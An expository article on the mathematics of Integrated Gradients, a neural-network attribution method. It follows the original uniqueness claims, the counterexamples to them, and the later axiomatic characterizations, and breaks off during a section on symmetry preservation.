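# The uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients and their mathematical correction

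## 2017: Integrated Gradients and the claim that it is unique

Integrated Gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. If a network classifies a photograph as a fireboat, the method gives each pixel a number that measures how much it contributed to the "fireboat" score. Researchers call the full list of numbers an attribution, and they call the pixels, or whatever else a model takes as input, its features. Three Google researchers, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They listed a few properties, or axioms, that a good attribution method should have, and argued mathematically that only Integrated Gradients satisfies them all. Mathematicians later found counterexamples to both steps of that argument, and then proved uniqueness under further conditions.

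### Attributions and baselines

Attribution is easy in a linear model because the output is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the value of one feature. A feature's contribution is its own term. A deep network has no such coefficients, and the closest substitute is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives. Each partial derivative measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

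However, the gradient can fail to account for nearly all of a network's score. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), the authors' account for lay readers on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes an image for which a network's "fireboat" score was 0.999961. Multiplying every pixel's value by its gradient and summing gives about 0.00005. This happens because the score saturates. If one brightens the image gradually from black, the score jumps early and levels off once the image has about a fifth of its full brightness. At the actual image, the slope is therefore close to zero, even for the pixels that show the boat.

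A feature's contribution is measured relative to a reference input, called the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image as the baseline for object recognition, and generally recommends a baseline on which the network's output is near zero. The model is a function $F$ of $n$ features, the input is $x$, and the baseline is $x'$. An attribution method turns $F$, $x$ and $x'$ into $n$ numbers, one per feature.

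The fireboat failure motivates an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a), which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom for the one-feature model $\min(x, 5)$ with baseline 0 and input 8. The output rises from 0 to 5, but the gradient at 8 is zero.

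The other starting axiom is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Gradients satisfy this axiom because they depend only on the function. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer, violate it.

### The straight path

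Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input, where the plain gradient looks only at the end point. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral averages the derivative with respect to feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the feature's change from baseline to input. For a photograph with a black baseline, this means averaging the gradients at every level of brightness from black to the original. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points approximates the integral, and each point requires one gradient computation.

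For example, let $F = x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path both features equal $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2 = \alpha^2$, which integrates to $1/3$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, which integrates to $2/3$. Integrated Gradients returns $(1/3, 2/3)$, which adds up to the change in output. The plain gradient at the input is $(1, 2)$, which adds up to three times that change.

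The attributions $1/3$ and $2/3$ add up to 1 because the attributions always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the gradient theorem, the version of the fundamental theorem of calculus for paths. Completeness also implies Sensitivity(a) here. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so when only one feature differs, it receives the entire change in output.

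### Other paths, and the Shapley value

Nothing in the completeness argument needs the path to be straight. Let $\gamma$ be any smooth path that starts at the baseline and ends at the input, with $\gamma_i(\alpha)$ the value of feature $i$ at time $\alpha$. The attribution along $\gamma$ is

$$\mathrm{Path}^{\gamma}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

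An attribution method of this form is called a path method, and Integrated Gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. The 2017 paper introduces the other paths as ones that interpolate monotonically, meaning that no feature's value reverses direction.

Different paths can give very different attributions. For $F = x_1x_2^2$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 0 does not change the output, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 then increases the output from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 1. The result is $(0, 1)$, whereas raising $x_2$ first gives $(1, 0)$. Both attributions are complete, so completeness does not help in choosing between them.

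Averaging the two gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, which is the Shapley value of the example. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over all possible orders. For a model with a baseline, "joining" means switching a feature from its baseline value to its input value. Each order then gives a path along the edges of a box, from the baseline at one corner to the input at the opposite corner. With $n$ features there are $n!$ such paths, and the Shapley value is the average of their attributions.

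The straight path is the diagonal of that same box. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, relate the two methods by dividing each feature's movement into many small steps, treating each step as a separate player, and computing the Shapley value of this larger game. As the steps shrink, the random walks through the box concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth model the result approaches Integrated Gradients. Both methods can therefore reasonably be called the Shapley value for continuous features. They agree on $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, where both split the output equally. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that they agree for all inputs and baselines exactly when the model is a sum of two kinds of terms: products in which no feature appears to a power above one, and functions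 of a single feature. The methods differ on $x_1x_2^2$ because it multiplies $x_1$ by the square of $x_2$.

One example in that 2011 paper, which had nothing to do with neural networks, is a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the product of the amount, the unit price and the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending rises by 86, but attributions based on the derivatives at the end point add up to 130.5. Integrating along the straight path assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86. Economists had been using the same integrals for decades to divide the cost of a shared project among its users. They call the straight-path version the Aumann-Shapley method, after a 1974 book.

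### Why the authors turned to axioms

The name "integrated gradients" and the general path formula appeared in November 2016, about four months before the uniqueness claim. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) defended the method mostly with experiments, and they openly acknowledged that the experiments settled little.

In one test they blacked out the 5,000 pixels with the highest attributions, about a tenth of the image, and measured how far the network's score fell. Over 150 images, the score fell further when they chose the pixels using Integrated Gradients than when they used the plain gradient. But a photograph with so many blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. In another test they took 100 images on which people had drawn boxes around the object. In 82 of them, Integrated Gradients put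 a larger share of its attribution inside the box than the gradient did. This evidence is also limited, because a network may legitimately use the surroundings. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, some of the attribution landed on the leaf. In the end they relied on what they called "eyeballing", which they admitted was subjective and open to cherry-picking.

By 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had concluded that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish the effects of the artificial images used in the test from those of a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. If an explanation highlights the background, the method may be wrong, or the network may really be relying on the background, and there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. Axioms avoid this problem because they concern what a method does with every possible function, including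 functions simple enough to check by hand. But the axioms must then narrow the choice of method, and Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance alone are far too weak for that. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods satisfy both. Their case for Integrated Gradients therefore adds more axioms and proceeds in two steps, first from all attribution methods to path methods and then from path methods to the straight line.

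### Proposition 2: only path methods qualify

The first step uses two further axioms. One, called Sensitivity(b) in the 2017 paper and dummy in the economics literature, requires that a feature on which the model does not depend get an attribution of zero. The other, linearity, requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions be the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, a model that averages the outputs of two networks should get the average of their attributions.

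Proposition 2 then states that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It is easy to show that path methods have these properties. For example, linearity holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and dummy holds because a feature that the model ignores has a derivative of zero everywhere. It is harder to prove that only path methods have them, because the proof must rule out every other possible attribution method.

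The paper does not prove this claim itself. It cites Friedman (2004), *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, whose theorem is about dividing the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. The paper applies the theorem on the grounds that cost sharing is mathematically the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero, where demands correspond to features and cost corresponds to the model's output. The match is close but imperfect, since a cost function never falls when demand rises, while a neural network's output often falls when a feature increases. Sun and Sundararajan were more careful in 2011. They listed this difference and wrote only that they "suspect" Friedman's result carries over to attribution. The 2017 paper states it as a proposition, based on the same theorem.

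A second mismatch is that the 2017 definition of a path method uses a single path, while the abstract of Friedman's article describes a representation of cost-sharing methods "as sums of path methods". The abstract of Friedman's earlier working paper uses the phrase "(possibly infinite) convex combination", meaning a weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) restores the weighted averages to the proposition and notes that they can preserve symmetry too.

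### Theorem 1: only the straight path preserves symmetry

Two features are symmetric for a model if swapping them never changes the output. An attribution method preserves symmetry if it gives two symmetric features equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. This requirement is hard to object to, because two features with the same role in the model and the same values give no reason to credit one more than the other.

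Theorem 1 states that Integrated Gradients is the unique path method that preserves symmetry. The proof is in the paper's appendix. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates the idea with $F = x_1x_2$ and a path in the unit square from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. The attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. The diagonal cuts the square in half, so it gives both features equal attributions. A path below the diagonal gives $x_1$ a smaller attribution than $x_2$, although the two features are interchangeable.

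A path could sag in one place and bulge in another so that the areas balance, so the appendix chooses a test function to suit the path. According to the proof, if the path is not straight, there must be a stretch on which one of two features is ahead of the other. The symmetric test function behaves like a product on that stretch and is constant along the rest of the path. Both features therefore receive attribution only on that stretch, where the one that lags receives more than the one that leads. This violates symmetry, so the proof concludes that the path must be straight. But the construction compares two features that start at the same value and end at the same value, and the proof leaves open the case where they don't.

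### What the authors conceded

Sundararajan and colleagues are more cautious in the prose around their theorems than in the theorems themselves. They introduce the second step as an argument that Integrated Gradients is "somehow canonical" among path methods, and their first reason is that a straight line is mathematically the simplest path. On The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, they called it "essentially the unique method" with the listed properties, and added an important qualification in parentheses, "up to certain convex combinations".

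Remark 5 of the paper explains the parenthesis. If averages over several paths are allowed, other methods also satisfy all the axioms, including the Shapley value. The paper's example is the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so only changes in $x_1$ affect the output, and Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley value averages over the two paths that change one feature at a time. On each path, the first change has no effect because the other feature is still zero, and the second raises the output by 1, so each feature receives $1/2$ on average. Either answer is defensible. Integrated Gradients credits the feature that was limiting the output, while the Shapley value reflects that the output could not have risen without both. In the paper's words, preferring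 one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" raises practical objections to the Shapley value instead. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be switched on in far too many orders to compute them all, so one can only sample. The paths along the edges also pass through strange inputs in which some pixels come from the photograph and the rest are black, and the paper speculates that a network's behaviour on such inputs could distort the attributions. These are sensible reasons for an engineer to prefer the straight path, but they are not axioms and neither proof uses them.

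Remark 5 also raises a problem for Proposition 2. The Shapley value satisfies implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and it is an average over many paths. If "path method" means a method with a single path, the proposition is therefore false by the paper's own example. If the term includes averages, as it did in Sun and Sundararajan's 2011 definition, the example is no longer a counterexample, but the uniqueness argument has a gap. Proposition 2 then narrows the candidates to averages of path methods, while Theorem 1 identifies a unique method only among those with a single path.

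Many methods still satisfy all the axioms. Averaging preserves each axiom, so any fixed weighted average of Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfies them all. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, such averages can give $x_1$ any share between $1/3$ and $1/2$. Sundararajan and Najmi later acknowledged that, with continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry preservation, and that a uniqueness result "requires further axioms".

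## 2020 to 2022: counterexamples to the uniqueness claims

In March 2021, the mathematicians Lerma and Lucas showed that the second step of the 2017 argument, from path methods to the straight line, fails because Integrated Gradients is not the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) then gave a counterexample to the first step, from all attribution methods to path methods, in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Nobody would want to use the methods in these counterexamples. But a uniqueness claim covers every possible method, so if an odd one satisfies all the axioms, the reason for rejecting it must come from outside the axioms.

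### Curved paths that preserve symmetry

The 2017 proof uses a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, so symmetry preservation applies to every symmetric pair. In a photograph, most pixels have different values, and the axiom does not constrain such pairs. A path method picks a path for each combination of baseline and input, and can therefore preserve symmetry while using straight paths for some combinations and curved paths for others.

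Lerma and Lucas wrote down such a rule for two features. With baseline $(p_1, p_2)$ and input $(q_1, q_2)$, the value of feature $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\gamma_i(t) = p_i + t(q_i - p_i) + t(t-1)\,c\,\mathrm{sgn}(q_i - p_i), \qquad c = (p_1-p_2)^2 + (q_1-q_2)^2 .$$

The first two terms describe the straight path, and the third bends it. The number $c$ is zero exactly when the two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so the path is straight in every case the axiom covers. In other cases it generally curves. For $F = x_1x_2$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, 1/2)$, this path gives attributions of $11/48$ and $13/48$, while Integrated Gradients gives each feature $12/48$.

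Lerma and Lucas included the sign function to keep the path monotone, but it does so only if $c$ is no larger than the distance each feature has to travel. From $(0,0)$ to $(1, 0.1)$, for example, $c$ is 0.81, and the second feature drops below zero before it rises to 0.1. A simpler rule avoids this problem. In an appendix, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, let feature $i$ move as

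$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2} .$$

No feature ever reverses direction here. Two features with the same starting value and the same final value have the same exponent, so they move together and receive equal attributions whenever the model is symmetric in them. Features that travel different distances move at different rates. From $(0,0)$ to $(1, 1/2)$, feature 1 moves as $t$ and feature 2 as $\tfrac12 t^{1/4}$, which covers most of its distance early on. For $F = x_1x_2$, the attribution to feature 1 is

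$$\int_0^1 \tfrac12 t^{1/4}\, dt = 0.4 ,$$

and feature 2 gets the remaining 0.1. Integrated Gradients gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. Both methods preserve symmetry, and they disagree by a wide margin on a very simple model.

Extending the axiom to features with unequal values still does not single out Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a version in which swapping the values of two symmetric features, in both the input and the baseline, must also swap their attributions. This stronger axiom links the paths for mirrored problems but does not force either path to be straight. For example, let the path from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ raise feature 1 first and then feature 2, let the path from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$ be its mirror image, and keep straight lines everywhere else. On $x_1x_2$, the first path gives $(0, 2)$ and its mirror image gives $(2, 0)$, as the stronger axiom requires, but Integrated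 Gradients gives $(1/2, 3/2)$ for the first pair of points.

### What survives of the symmetry theorem

Lerma and Lucas also proved the part of the theorem that holds. Suppose the path is strictly monotone and two features share a starting value and an ending value. The path then gives them equal attributions for every model that is symmetric in them if and only if the two features have equal values at every point on the path. Their proof follows the one from 2017 but corrects errors in it, such as a test function with two conflicting definitions in the region where one feature is low and the other is high.

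Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed only that the model is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase is a standard counterexample. It is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas therefore require the model to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steep it can be, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. The second condition can fail for ordinary networks. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink along the diagonal, where its partial derivatives do not exist, so Integrated Gradients is undefined on the path from baseline $(0,0)$ to input $(1,1)$.

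Lerma and Lucas still do not recommend curved paths. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines, the simplest paths that work, without a justification for the replacement. This seems right as practical advice, but simplicity was already the informal argument for straight lines in 2017, and the symmetry theorem was meant to provide a firmer one.

### What Friedman's theorem assumes

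The first step, Proposition 2, relies on Friedman's theorem about cost sharing. The theorem assumes that participants' demands start from zero and that the cost is a smooth function of those demands that never falls when a demand rises. Under these assumptions, any method that divides the whole cost into non-negative shares, satisfies dummy, and is additive (linearity restricted to plain sums) is a weighted average of path methods with monotone paths.

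Neural networks break all of these assumptions. They have non-zero baselines and outputs that can fall, and many are not smooth because they contain ReLUs, which compute $\max(z, 0)$ and so have a kink at zero. Their attributions can also be negative, as they should be when a feature lowers the output.

A non-zero baseline matters fairly little, since one can measure each feature from its baseline value. Outputs that fall as a feature increases are also manageable, because any model with bounded slopes is the difference of two non-decreasing models. By linearity, its attributions are the difference of theirs. For example, $x_1 - x_2$ is $2x_1$ minus $(x_1 + x_2)$. Kinks are harder to handle, as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows.

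The serious loss is the sign of the shares. In cost sharing, a method that paid someone to take part would make little sense, so non-negative shares belong to the definition of a method and do not appear in the list of axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues took over the axioms without this part of the definition. They could not have kept it unchanged, since it would forbid the negative attributions that networks need. (The condition that later repaired the proposition, non-decreasing positivity, forbids them only where no feature lowers the output on its way from baseline to input.)

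### A path that turns back

Lundstrom and colleagues exploit the missing condition with a detour. Take $F = x_1x_2$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. Only the first feature differs between the two points, and the output is 0 at both. The detour runs along three sides of the unit square:

1. From $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, feature 2 rises while feature 1 is zero. The output stays at 0, so neither feature receives anything.
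2. From $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, feature 1 rises while feature 2 is 1. The output rises by 1, and feature 1 gets the credit.
3. From $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, feature 2 falls back to zero. The output falls by 1, and feature 2 gets the blame.

The attribution is $(1, -1)$, which sums to 0, as completeness requires. Like any path method, the detour also satisfies implementation invariance, linearity and dummy. The example extends to a full attribution method that uses the detour for this baseline and input and straight lines for all others.

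No average of monotone paths can give this answer. A monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ has to keep feature 2 at zero, since any rise would need a later fall. The product is then zero along the whole path, so every monotone path, and every average of them, gives $(0,0)$. Methods outside the class that Friedman's theorem describes can therefore satisfy the four axioms. In *GRALIS*, a proposal for combining several attribution methods in one formula, Fanale (2026) also notes that allowing paths to turn back gives a strictly broader class than averages of monotone paths.

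### Is there a reading on which Proposition 2 is true?

The counterexamples to Proposition 2 so far depend on what "path method" means. If each method must use a single path, the Shapley value is a counterexample, as Remark 5 of the 2017 paper already implied. If averages over paths also count as path methods but the paths must be monotone, the detour is a counterexample. Allowing averages over all paths, including those that turn back, would make the detour a path method, so it would no longer be a counterexample.

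The length of the paths must still be limited. Going once round the whole unit square, in the direction of the detour, adds $(1, -1)$ to the attributions for $x_1x_2$, and $N$ times round adds $(N, -N)$, so without a limit an average over such paths may not exist. In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues stated the remaining version, with averages over paths of bounded length, as their Conjecture 1. They left it open, and no proof or refutation seems to have been published since.

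For methods that only need to handle twice-differentiable models, however, a short construction shows that the answer is no. Fix a point $p$ once and for all, and change Integrated Gradients by moving some credit from feature 2 to feature 1:

$$A_1(F) = \mathrm{IG}_1(F) + \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}(p), \qquad A_2(F) = \mathrm{IG}_2(F) - \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}(p) .$$

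One counterexample modifies Integrated Gradients by adding a mixed derivative to feature 1's attribution and subtracting it from feature 2's. All other features keep their Integrated Gradients attributions. The mixed derivative measures how much the effect of one of these two features depends on the value of the other. The two changes cancel in the sum, so completeness holds. Linearity holds because derivatives are linear, and implementation invariance holds because the method depends only on the function the model computes. If the model ignores feature 1 or feature 2, the mixed derivative is zero, so dummy holds too. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the method gives $(3/2, -1/2)$.

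To see that no average of bounded-length paths gives this method, consider the models

$$F_k(x) = \frac{x_1 \sin\big(k(x_2 - p_2)\big)}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

The derivative of $F_k$ with respect to $x_1$ is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$ in absolute value. A path of length at most $L$ therefore gives feature 1 an attribution of at most $L/\sqrt{k}$, and so does any average of such paths. As $k$ grows, this bound shrinks to zero, but the sine wave gets steeper and the mixed derivative of $F_k$ at $p$ grows as $\sqrt{k}$. Once $k$ is larger than $2L$, the new method gives feature 1 a larger attribution than any average of such paths can. This holds for every $L$, so the method is not an average of paths of bounded length.

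The construction does not cover methods that must also handle ReLU networks. For any point $p$, some ReLU network has a kink there and no mixed derivative, so the formula is undefined. The conjecture could still hold for methods that must assign attributions to every ReLU network. For smooth models, though, the four axioms allow a method that depends on the curvature at an arbitrary point, possibly far from both the baseline and the input.

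### Two more claims borrowed from cost sharing

In 2020 Sundararajan co-authored two more papers that took uniqueness results from the cost-sharing literature, and Lundstrom and colleagues criticise both. *Attribution in Scale and Space*, by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, is one of them and introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients for images. The variant's path starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it.

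A looping path shows why the borrowed result does not carry over. The path starts at $(0,0)$, goes once around the unit square through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then follows the diagonal to $(1,1)$. For the model $x_1x_2^2$, feature 2 gets 1 on the side from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and feature 1 gets $-1$ on the side from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$. The other two sides contribute nothing. The diagonal adds the Integrated Gradients attribution, $(1/3, 2/3)$, so the total is $(-2/3, 5/3)$. A monotone path could not give feature 1 a negative attribution, because raising either feature never lowers this model's output on the unit square.

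The looping method also satisfies Sensitivity(a), so adding that requirement does not rule it out. Sensitivity(a) requires that a feature get a non-zero attribution if it alone differs between the baseline and the input and the output changes. For other baselines and inputs, one can stretch the same loop to fit the box between them. If only one feature differs, the box collapses to a line segment, the loop runs back and forth along it, and that feature receives the entire change in output.

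The other paper is by Sundararajan and Najmi, who attempted a more careful transfer. They saw that cost sharing and attribution are different problems, and in the version dated February 2020 they tried to reduce one to the other with the help of an axiom called affine scale invariance. Let $T$ change the units and the zero point of one feature, replacing $x_i$ with $cx_i + d$ for some non-zero $c$. The axiom requires that

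$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, F \circ T^{-1}\big) ,$$

where $F \circ T^{-1}$ is the model adjusted to accept the new units. Whether a weather model takes its temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit should make no difference to the attributions. This is a real restriction. The curved path that gave $(0.4, 0.1)$ for $x_1x_2$ violates it, because if one doubles the scale of feature 2, so that its value is 1 instead of $1/2$, the path becomes straight and the attributions change to $(0.25, 0.25)$.

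Their reduction uses affine scale invariance to move the baseline to zero and make all input values non-negative. It then uses linearity to write the model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions, as in the example of $x_1 - x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the attributions for any model are differences between cost shares in two cost-sharing problems, so that uniqueness theorems from economics apply directly. From a 1999 theorem by Friedman and Hervé Moulin they derive that Integrated Gradients is the unique method satisfying linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and proportionality. (Proportionality says that if the baseline is zero and only the sum of the features matters, attributions are proportional to the features' values.)

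Although the two new problems are cost-sharing problems, an attribution method need not solve them the way a cost-sharing method would. For example, a method that gives every feature $F(x') - F(x)$ satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, the only two axioms that the reduction assumes. For the cost $x_1 + x_2$, with zero baseline and input $(1,1)$, this method gives each feature $-2$, whereas cost shares would have to be non-negative and add up to 2.

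Sundararajan and Najmi's result for Integrated Gradients is false as stated, because doubling every Integrated Gradients attribution gives another method with all five listed properties. The doubled method violates completeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi probably took for granted. They describe completeness as "part of the framing of the attribution problem" and include it, under the name efficiency, when they quote the cost-sharing theorem for the Shapley value. However, they don't list it in the reduction or in the result for Integrated Gradients.

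Adding completeness rules out the doubled method but does not make the reduction valid. The looping method satisfies linearity, affine scale invariance and completeness, but gives feature 1 a share of $-2/3$ in the non-decreasing cost $x_1x_2^2$. It violates symmetry, giving $(-1/2, 3/2)$ on $x_1x_2$, so it is not a counterexample to the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients under the full list of axioms. But it does show that the proof needs non-negative shares, which the reduction does not guarantee.

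## 2022 to 2025: the extra conditions under which uniqueness is proved

The three uniqueness claims that relied on cost-sharing theorems all lacked the same assumption, that shares are never negative. In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues restored it as an axiom, adapted to models whose output can fall. They call a model non-decreasing from baseline to input if its output never drops along any monotone path between them. Their axiom, non-decreasing positivity, requires that no feature receives a negative attribution for such a model.

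The reasoning is that if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value can never lower the output, no feature should get a negative attribution. The axiom does not restrict the signs of attributions for other models, so feature 2 can still get a negative attribution for $x_1 - x_2$.

This condition rules out the detour, the looping path and the method that adds a mixed derivative, because each gives a negative attribution for some model that is non-decreasing from baseline to input.

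### The repaired first step

Lundstrom and colleagues proved their theorem for continuously differentiable models, whose slopes exist everywhere and change without jumps. An attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods:

$$A_i(x, x', F) = \int \mathrm{Path}^{\gamma}_i(x)\, d\mu(\gamma) .$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the monotone paths from $x'$ to $x$. It can depend on the baseline and the input, but not on the model.

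One direction is easy. If the model is non-decreasing, then along a monotone path each feature's slope and its direction of travel never have opposite signs, so no attribution is negative. The other direction takes five steps:

1. Ignore the model outside the box between baseline and input. If two models agree on the box, their difference is zero there, so both the difference and its negative are non-decreasing. Neither can have a negative attribution, and by linearity one set of attributions is minus the other, so both are zero. The two models therefore get the same attributions.
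2. Shift and reflect the features. Measuring each feature from its baseline value, and reversing those that end below it, gives a problem with baseline zero and no negative inputs. Subtracting a constant makes the output at the baseline zero, and by dummy this changes no attribution.
3. Add a linear term. The slopes are bounded on the box, so for large enough coefficients $c_i$ the model $F + \sum_i c_i x_i$ never falls when a feature rises.
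4. Apply Friedman's theorem. Non-decreasing positivity now supplies the non-negative shares that the theorem assumes, so the attributions of the enlarged model are an average over monotone paths.
5. Subtract the linear term. Linearity, dummy and completeness force feature $i$ to receive exactly $c_i x_i$ for it, and every path gives the same amount. Removing it from both sides leaves the average for $F$, with the same weights.

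For example, $x_1 - 2x_1x_2$ falls from 0 to $-1$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Adding $x_1 + 2x_2$ gives $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which never decreases on the unit square as either input increases. Integrated Gradients assigns this sum the attribution $(1, 1)$. Subtracting $(1, 2)$, the attribution for $x_1 + 2x_2$, leaves $(0, -1)$, the attribution for the original model.

In 2025 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restated the theorem for real-analytic models, which agree with their Taylor series near every point. This smaller class needs its own argument, because a method that has to handle fewer models has fewer chances to violate an axiom. The axioms imply that if the slope in feature $i$ stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ on the box, the attribution to feature $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance that feature travels. Polynomials, which are real-analytic, can approximate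 any continuously differentiable model and its slopes arbitrarily closely. A method for real-analytic models therefore extends to continuously differentiable ones, where the original proof applies.

The theorem repairs Proposition 2, but the class of methods it describes is large and still includes both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the four axioms allow any split of the attribution between the two variables, from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$.

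### Networks with kinks

Lundstrom and colleagues then extended the theorem to networks that combine real-analytic layers with ReLUs or maxima. They first showed that the kinks of such a network have zero volume in the box. On smooth models, any method that satisfies the four axioms is a weighted average over paths. The same weighted average gives the method's attribution for one of these networks if the method gives the network an attribution and almost every path, under those weights, spends no time on the kinks.

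The proof uses smooth models to bound the network's attributions from below and above. For each feature, there are smooth models whose slope in that feature stays below the network's and approaches it wherever the network has a slope. If the feature's value rises from baseline to input, non-decreasing positivity implies that its attribution for the network is at least as large as its attribution for each of these models. Smooth models whose slopes approach the network's from above give the opposite inequality.

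The condition on the paths matters for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients is undefined here because the straight path runs entirely along the kink at $x_1 = x_2$, even though the kink has no area. The Shapley value is still defined because its two paths touch the kink only at their ends. They give $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which average to $(1/2, 1/2)$.

Smoothing the kink does not define Integrated Gradients uniquely here, because the attributions depend on the choice of smoothing function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU with the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, which approaches $\max(z, 0)$ as $\alpha$ grows. They prove that the smoothed network's attributions approach those of the original if almost none of the straight path lies on the kinks, a condition that fails in this example. If the maximum is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1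 - x_2) + x_2$, softplus gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for every $\alpha$. But $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z + 1})/\alpha$ also approaches the ReLU and gives about $(0.73, 0.27)$.

### Four characterizations of the straight path

Singling out Integrated Gradients within this large class requires further axioms. In May 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published four sets of axioms in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that each do this. Their definition of an attribution method already includes implementation invariance, since a method depends on the network only through the function it computes.

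| Distinctive axiom | Also assumed | Methods covered | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation | Affine scale invariance | Single monotone path methods | Real-analytic models and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Affine scale invariance, linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | All attribution methods | Real-analytic models and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy; for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity | All attribution methods | Real-analytic models and ReLU networks |
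| Rule for dividing monomials | Linearity, continuity under Taylor approximation | All attribution methods | Real-analytic models, with a restriction discussed below |

The results for ReLU networks cover only the cases in which Integrated Gradients is defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, write that each characterization fixes "the attribution class and the path in advance". This is too strong, because only the first characterization assumes that there is a path, and the straightness of that path is proved rather than assumed.

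### Symmetry preservation with a single path

Symmetry preservation alone allows curved paths, even in the strengthened version that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried. Adding affine scale invariance rules out curved paths because it links the paths for different baselines and inputs.

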